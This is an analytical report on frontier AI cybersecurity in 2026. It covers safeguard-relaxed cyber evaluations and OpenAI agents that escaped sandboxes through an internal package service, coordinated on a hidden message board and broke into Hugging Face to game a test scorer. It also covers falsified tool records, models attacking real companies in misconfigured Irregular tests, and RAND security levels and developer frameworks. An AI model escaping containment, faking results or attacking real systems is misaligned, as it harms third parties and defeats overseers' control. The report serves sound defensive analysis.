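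OpenAI concedes that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", so it relaxes them for people whose identity it has checked. Blue access removes the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this helps with investigating incidents and managing security flaws, but it barely affects the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, where the completion rate rises from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier cyber model for approved users, completed 57.3%. OpenAI says it trained its newer cyber model partly because researchers kept running into refusals.

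Similarly, Anthropic's Defense Access tier explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still get some refusals while it refines the safeguards. Anthropic has also loosened the safeguards on its public models, and expected those on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

Both answers work best for organisations that apply before they need help. Anthropic's two-day target is quick for a business application, but one intruder in Anthropic's misuse report needed only about three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator also has to switch on the access after approval. Neither company seems to offer a faster route for a victim in the middle of an attack. Such a route would be risky because attackers would claim to be victims, as they already claim to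 be authorised testers.

A company can prepare by getting approval early and keeping a downloadable model ready on its own computers. The downloadable model may be less capable, but nobody can withdraw it. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. A company that had relied on either model to investigate a break-in would have had to find another one.

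## Test environments and models that break out of them

Developers also switch off safeguards for their own tests of how well a new model can attack computer systems. In 2026, models in several of these tests broke into real organisations. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models also took control of some of the company's own research systems.

### What a cyber evaluation is

Cyber evaluations measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, which security specialists also use for practice. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a simulated machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI's July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model has to turn a specific flaw in a program into a working attack.

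A developer needs to know how dangerous a model would be without safeguards before it can decide how strong those safeguards should be. Tests can't measure this if the safeguards make the model refuse. OpenAI therefore runs cyber evaluations without its classifiers, the programs that normally stop a model from doing high-risk cyber work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar practice. The tested models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to the models it offers the public.

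Testers rely on containment instead. They run the model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's programs can reach.

### Why sandboxes had lighter security

A sandbox for hacking tests contains only invented companies and secrets, so a thief would gain little by breaking into one. Anthropic concedes that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk". Security staff who rank systems by what they hold would put it near the bottom.

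Researchers also need sandboxes to be convenient. They run tens of thousands at a time, and the models in them often have to install software. OpenAI blocked direct internet access for many of these tests but let the models fetch software packages through a service it hosted internally. Many tests shared the same service and credential. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

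OpenAI's monitoring followed similar priorities. The company already had AI monitors that read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it used them mainly on coding agents inside the company and on major training runs, where a capable model might also have access to sensitive systems. The monitors did not run on the July evaluations.

These choices made sense while models were poor attackers. But even if a sandbox holds nothing valuable, the model inside it can now be a skilled attacker, and in a cyber evaluation the developer has removed the model's safeguards and told it to attack something.

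### Warning signs in May and June

The first signs came from ordinary training runs. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents was given a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't download, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

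By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. On the same day, agents in a run that did have limited internet access found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

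On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was systematically probing the research network. Responders correctly traced the probing to the evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

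OpenAI hasn't explained that advice in detail. One likely reason for the advice is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm about it is easy to explain away. The responders had the right facts, but apparently discounted the danger because it came from a test.

The agents were so active that the package service crashed on 4 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though the response leaders didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. These steps closed one route out, but OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July without having asked why its models had been looking for one.

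### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and one of them started a new message board. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained keys to the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from one compromised server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

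Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion, with the help of an open-weight model after hosted models had refused to assist. They announced the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

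### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI discovered its part in the incident because agents were still attacking OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service. Agents running a different unreleased model had found keys that earlier agents left there, and had used them to regain administrator access.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets from an internal system at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During the run, agents also made changes that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet, so an outsider might briefly have had a new way in.

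On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems. While investigating that break-in, it had also seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) added a week later that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nothing in its description of the incident suggests that agents copied model weights, but they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so an outside thief who gained that access and read 956 secrets would probably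 have succeeded by that measure.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers spend six days on its premises. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report, both published on 26 August.

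In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents divided up the work, and a few coordinators assigned tasks to hundreds of others.

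Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and received full marks.

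OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), largely agrees with the outside researchers about the scorer. It also quotes agents that called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and refused to join, but more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part.

Hugging Face was also somewhat lucky. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

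The researchers acknowledge that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although some of the attackers had run the same model, and that they caught it making mistakes. About 7% of the agents' transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified, mostly as small experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not assess the extent of the security damage or OpenAI's response, so the public figures of 956 secrets and 41 servers come from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped validate its key findings.

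### The tests that Irregular left open

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers, had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

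Four of the runs affected the same organisation. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company when it had trouble reaching the simulated one. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude then used credentials stolen from that company to continue the attack. In the remaining test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

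Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This is fair about internet access, because Claude didn't break any barrier to get it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. The research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

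The same kind of mistake affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name. It is not publicly known whether this was the same organisation as in Anthropic's case. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters that Anthropic had already disclosed the same issue and that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape". Irregular also said that no issues remained open and that it was writing a paper on safer testing.

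Google disclosed its case last. It said on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May, according to Wu (2026) in *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*. Wu cites the Wall Street Journal's account that Irregular ran the tests, and that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google had known since late July and had made sure the three companies were told, but it informed the public only after journalists asked. It said disclosure was unnecessary because the models had done no harm and had stopped when they found that the systems were real.

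Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already described the problem by then, so Google's silence probably didn't leave anyone exposed, but it did make the problem look rarer than it was. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse.

### Open doors and broken locks

The UK's AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions identified which networks the models could attack, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts,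 none of them successful and none known to have caused harm. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models.

| Test | How the models reached the internet | Result | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, July | They defeated the controls | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, up to three months later |
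| Google's, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies | Not publicly known |
| Meta's, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at one company | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI's, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at one website | Irregular |
| AISI's | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions | AISI |

Press reports sometimes blur these differences. Moon (2026) is headlined *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, but the article's own summary blames a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Break-ins that follow a misconfiguration are poor evidence that a model can escape a properly configured environment. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

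The two failures also need different remedies. A tester could have found the open connection beforehand by trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox. The same check on OpenAI's sandbox would have shown that direct access was blocked, as intended. OpenAI had tested its sandbox but missed the flaws because nobody knew about them. A developer needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, and someone watching for attempts to cross it, to guard against unknown flaws.

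Four competing developers used Irregular as a supplier, and its mistake led to break-ins by models from all four. None of the developers seems to have checked the connection well enough to catch the mistake, though each was giving Irregular a model with reduced safeguards.

### An intruder that starts inside

Most of a developer's defences are designed to stop attackers outside its network. The agents in OpenAI's July tests started inside its research network, with access to an internal service and more computing power than most criminals could afford. Malicious employees also start with inside access, so some of the defences against them apply to agents too. One is least privilege, under which each test would have its own credential, limited to what that test needs, so that a stolen credential would not give access to anything else.

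OpenAI's agents shared a package service and, until early July, a credential for it, which connected tests that were supposed to be separate. Agents used the service to pass on stolen logins and working methods. Keys left behind by one group of agents helped a different model take over the service on 19 July, after that group had finished. Similarly, in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

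Agents can be far more likely to break into a system if they can communicate. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any particular one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 0.12%. If the agents share what they learn, each discovery can come from a different agent, and the chance of success rises above 99.99%. The real benefit would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, but a developer who calculates the risk from a single agent could still badly underestimate it.

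OpenAI also had several chances to notice the pattern. A team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again on 27 June, and the crash in July revealed a takeover of the service behind the board. Each group dealt only with the event it had seen. The July responders removed the flaw and the credential, which would have been a reasonable response to a single break-in. Together, the three reports would have shown that the models kept looking for ways out and told one another when they found them.

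### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also removed the package service from its research sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

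The incident was one reason, but OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Experts told Fortune that the investigation's computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

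High-risk tests now run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so compromising one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power this work uses.

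The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If this rule had covered the alert on 19 July, the tests should have stopped by about 12:33, well before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June, because responders had found that alert to be genuine.

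OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because OpenAI improved them after it knew what to look for. An agent that tried something new might be harder to catch. An earlier alert also would not help much if the person who received it again decided that the test could continue, so the new rules about who must stop a test may matter as much as the monitors.

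OpenAI is also changing how it trains models, after its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and probing the systems around them. The company now gives more reward to models that report a broken task or stop safely, and is developing training to teach them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The three researchers at OpenAI could run GPT-5.6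 Sol but not the research model, and the agreed scope of their work excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

### What this predicts about outside attackers

Inside OpenAI, the agents started with access that an outsider would first have to gain, perhaps through a stolen login. They had no such advantage against Hugging Face, a working company with its own security staff. They broke in from the public internet, starting with credentials that anyone could have found. The Hugging Face attack is therefore better evidence about real intrusions than tests on AISI's simulated networks, which have no such defenders.

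Even so, an ordinary customer could not easily repeat it. The public versions of OpenAI's models have classifiers that OpenAI says would have flagged this kind of work. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the usual ChatGPT instructions. That figure is reassuring about accidents, because it measures how often models do this unasked, but it doesn't show how often they would do it if an attacker asked.

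The research model is a further obstacle because outsiders can't get it. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork, and it did most of the difficult work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards, contributed much less. One of its agents repeated a break-in method that another agent had already found, and ran commands on a Hugging Face server. So Sol without safeguards could at least follow a stronger attacker, but the incident doesn't show that it could have led the attack.

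Money is probably not the main barrier for attackers. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. If 1,200 agents each produced five million tokens at $40 per million, the price of Mythos 5.2's output, the total would be $240,000. Rereading earlier text would add to the cost, and a real attacker might fail many times before succeeding. Still, $240,000 is within the $1 million budget that RAND attributes to criminal groups and industrial spies.

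A deliberate attacker would also waste less effort than the agents, which spent much of their time trying to fool a check that didn't exist and sometimes got in one another's way. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but made little attempt to hide from people. Criminals seeking money, or spies trying to stay unnoticed, might do more damage with fewer agents.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees OpenAI's case as more about containment than attackers, and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The exposed credentials support this view, because the agents would have had a harder time without them. The unknown flaws support it less, since nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist. But a company can still limit what such a flaw exposes by following the older advice to separate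 networks and keep access narrow.

OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents soon, and says many other models, including open-source ones, will reach comparable abilities. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months applies, downloadable models will match the models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. Users of the downloadable models could remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did for its tests, and no developer could switch the agents off.

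## What the published security levels promise and leave out

The best-known security standard for AI developers is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND set out in 2024. It is mainly about model weights, but nobody is known to have taken weights in the intrusions of 2026, which involved forum software, employees' devices, a contractor's login and several test environments. Developers also write security rules into their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain capability.

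### RAND's five levels

Each level matches one of RAND's five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop that class of attacker from stealing the weights. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks are needed, including all those from the levels below.

SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. A company at this level keeps sensitive data internal, gives people and software only the access they need, requires a second login step and installs software updates fairly often. It gets some of this by using modern cloud services. RAND considers SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

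SL2 is meant to stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. A company at this level stores weights only on servers, and staff use physical security keys for sensitive access. It also reviews its suppliers' security, pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and has external experts test its defences. RAND left insider threats out of SL2, although it calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

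SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. Fewer people can work with the weights, and they do so through software that makes the weights difficult to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. RAND assumes that attackers at this level will sometimes have access or knowledge that the company didn't expect, so it recommends two independent layers of security.

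SL4 has four independent layers and is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections. One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

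SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A company at this level keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It also supervises everyone who goes near the weights and has eight independent layers of security.

### How far a company can get alone

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. That is a serious problem for AI developers, who have to connect their models to the internet to sell them. RAND listed no such obstacle for SL4, but expected it to reduce companies' productivity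 and convenience much more than lower levels would.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses that nobody has publicly tested. RAND presents its lists as a guide for security teams and doesn't try to decide which level a company needs.

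Others have since tried to turn the highest level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that AI developers need data-centre standards that are designed for their work, preserve productivity and can change over time. It is a first revision of a specification, so it isn't evidence that any company has reached SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five parallel security levels for training methods. The top two could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

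No developer seems to have said publicly which level it has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If the estimate was right, most developers could not yet count on stopping a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

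### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

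The difference between Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 grew in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, but it reduced what ASL-3 security had to achieve. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 has no such exclusion.

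Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models was that many people would use them without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The comparison of likelihood is reasonable, but a developer can fix a jailbreak and can't recall stolen weights. The small number of capable employees is less reassuring, because it would take only one of them to steal the weights.

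Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its own models, so the 2025 exclusion of insiders presumably still applies.

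Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing than to security, because a company that protects its own weights makes them harder to steal whatever its competitors do. It still partly applies to security, because SL4 would slow the company's research and would achieve less if a thief could take an equally capable model from a competitor. Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

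The recommendation's security level also doesn't match its goal. For automated AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't do much more harm by stealing the weights. RAND designed SL4 to withstand states' standard operations and SL5 to withstand their highest-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a high priority. Anthropic partly acknowledges this by planning "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to its safety roadmap, the company had chosen and started two such projects by April 2026.

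Perhaps the most surprising omission is a threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their developers or users, and one for automated research. Yet it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to break into computers. The company may have strengthened its security for that model anyway, but its policy didn't specify a level of hacking ability that required it to.

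### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, sets High and Critical capability thresholds for cyber ability, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. At High, OpenAI requires security practices including layered defences, least privilege, round-the-clock monitoring and supplier checks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during the model's development.

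| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Replacing rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced groups | At least ASL-3; SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
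| Anthropic | Automating AI research or dramatically speeding up AI progress | State-backed teams, and insiders up to the chief executive | Security research and central logging; SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI | High capability | Outsiders and insiders | A list of security practices |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | Outsiders, insiders and models that act against their developer's intentions | Further safeguards during development |

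OpenAI's list of security practices doesn't exclude any class of attacker or specify how strong an attacker the practices should stop. Outsiders can at least see from Anthropic's exclusions what that company isn't promising. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers training data and customer data as well as weights, and includes contractor screening. It doesn't mention RAND's levels. It also says that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. By the end of May, OpenAI's agents had found a way around those restrictions.

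On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its test environments, strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

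OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but no new version seems to be public. OpenAI tightened its security before releasing Astra, so it kept to the spirit of the plan, but outsiders had no published standard for Critical models for judging the changes.

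METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with eleven other companies' policies. It lists protecting weights from unauthorised access as one of the elements they share, so the focus on weights is normal in the industry.

### Who checks

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI also has outside auditors check its security against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two general standards for managing information security. These audits are useful evidence that a company has working controls, but they don't rate the controls by which attackers they would stop. In November 2026, OpenAI announced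 that researchers from a security company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Such a test could reveal more than an audit if OpenAI published the results.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a risk report every three to six months, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must know how to test models for dangerous abilities, but they don't need experience in securing a network. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

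### What the levels mean for peripheral systems

RAND's lists include protections for a company's wider network as well as its model weights. However, a peripheral system that offers no route to the weights can fail completely without affecting the company's level.

At SL2, RAND recommends training staff about configuration errors, monitoring settings and making systems secure by default. Any of these measures might have prevented the exposure of Anthropic's unpublished files if the company had applied them to its website tool. But Anthropic apparently could have protected its model weights from theft without securing that tool.

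The levels cover a forum login better. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1, so a company that lets staff use their company login for its forum is following the advice. A different recommendation, "zero trust", protects against what Hacktron did at OpenAI. Under zero trust, each service checks every request instead of trusting it because of where it came from, and RAND expects more of this at each successive level. SL1 also includes regular updates, and the fix for the forum software was a year old. These measures work only if the company recognises that an attacker could go through its forum to reach the weights.

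Hacktron's route led to code, and RAND's 2024 levels don't cover the theft of training methods for its own sake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose levels under which companies would divide methods among small groups of people who need them. From the third level, companies would also formally classify the methods and separate the networks that hold them. A single large repository that many employees and their agents can search would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

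For contractors, RAND recommends reviewing suppliers' security at SL2 and making the supply chain as secure as the company itself at SL3. An SL3 developer should therefore have noticed weak controls at the firm through which outsiders reached Mythos. But the outsiders used the model without copying it, and RAND explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces. Anthropic's recommendations are broader because they cover harm from using a model as well as from stealing it.

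The security levels fit test environments worst. RAND says companies must protect weights in research environments, among other places, and at SL4 it recommends strict limits on which programs can run in a sandbox. These measures could also have hindered OpenAI's agents. But RAND was thinking of thieves who want the weights, and a model that leaves a sandbox to attack Hugging Face may never try to take them, so a developer could meet SL4 in full and still harm another company. OpenAI's August rules address this more directly by restricting what Astra can reach during tests. The company also promised to recommend security controls to the outside firms that run high-risk tests for it, but a recommendation might not have made Irregular close its open connection.

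### A human scale for AI-assisted attackers

To build its levels, RAND first listed 38 ways to attack a developer and had experts help rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for the attack it protects against.

AI can therefore make the lists out of date without any change at the company. Suppose RAND gave an attack a 1 for lone professionals and a 3 for criminal groups, which would put the defence against it in SL3. If a new model then lets lone professionals carry out the attack, the defence belongs in SL2. A company with only the 2024 SL2 measures can no longer rely on stopping the attackers SL2 is meant to stop. RAND warned that feasibility might change substantially, and there is now evidence that it has. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in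 a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The ratings also apply to a single operation, as RAND notes, so they don't reflect the extra danger from a group that uses AI to run many more attempts.

AI helps more with some attacks on RAND's list than with others. The list includes bribery, planted job candidates, hardware tampering and armed break-ins. A small group with a good model might be as skilled as a state agency at finding software flaws, but no better than other criminals at physically getting into a data centre. A single number from 1 to 5 describes such a group badly, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes in 2026. RAND's separate ratings for each attack would still be useful if someone updated them, and a developer could do this privately using its own models.

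A developer may now need some of SL4's software defences against criminals as well as states, while SL4's physical defences are still mostly for protection against state espionage. This makes the higher levels more urgent in some respects, but it also lets a company start with the measures that AI has made most necessary.

### Outside scores for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

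These scores are not security grades, because protection against model theft is only part of one of the study's four categories, risk treatment, where the median was 21%. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written, so a company with excellent security and a vague document would do badly. They looked more at whether companies had made commitments than at how good those commitments were, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its document.

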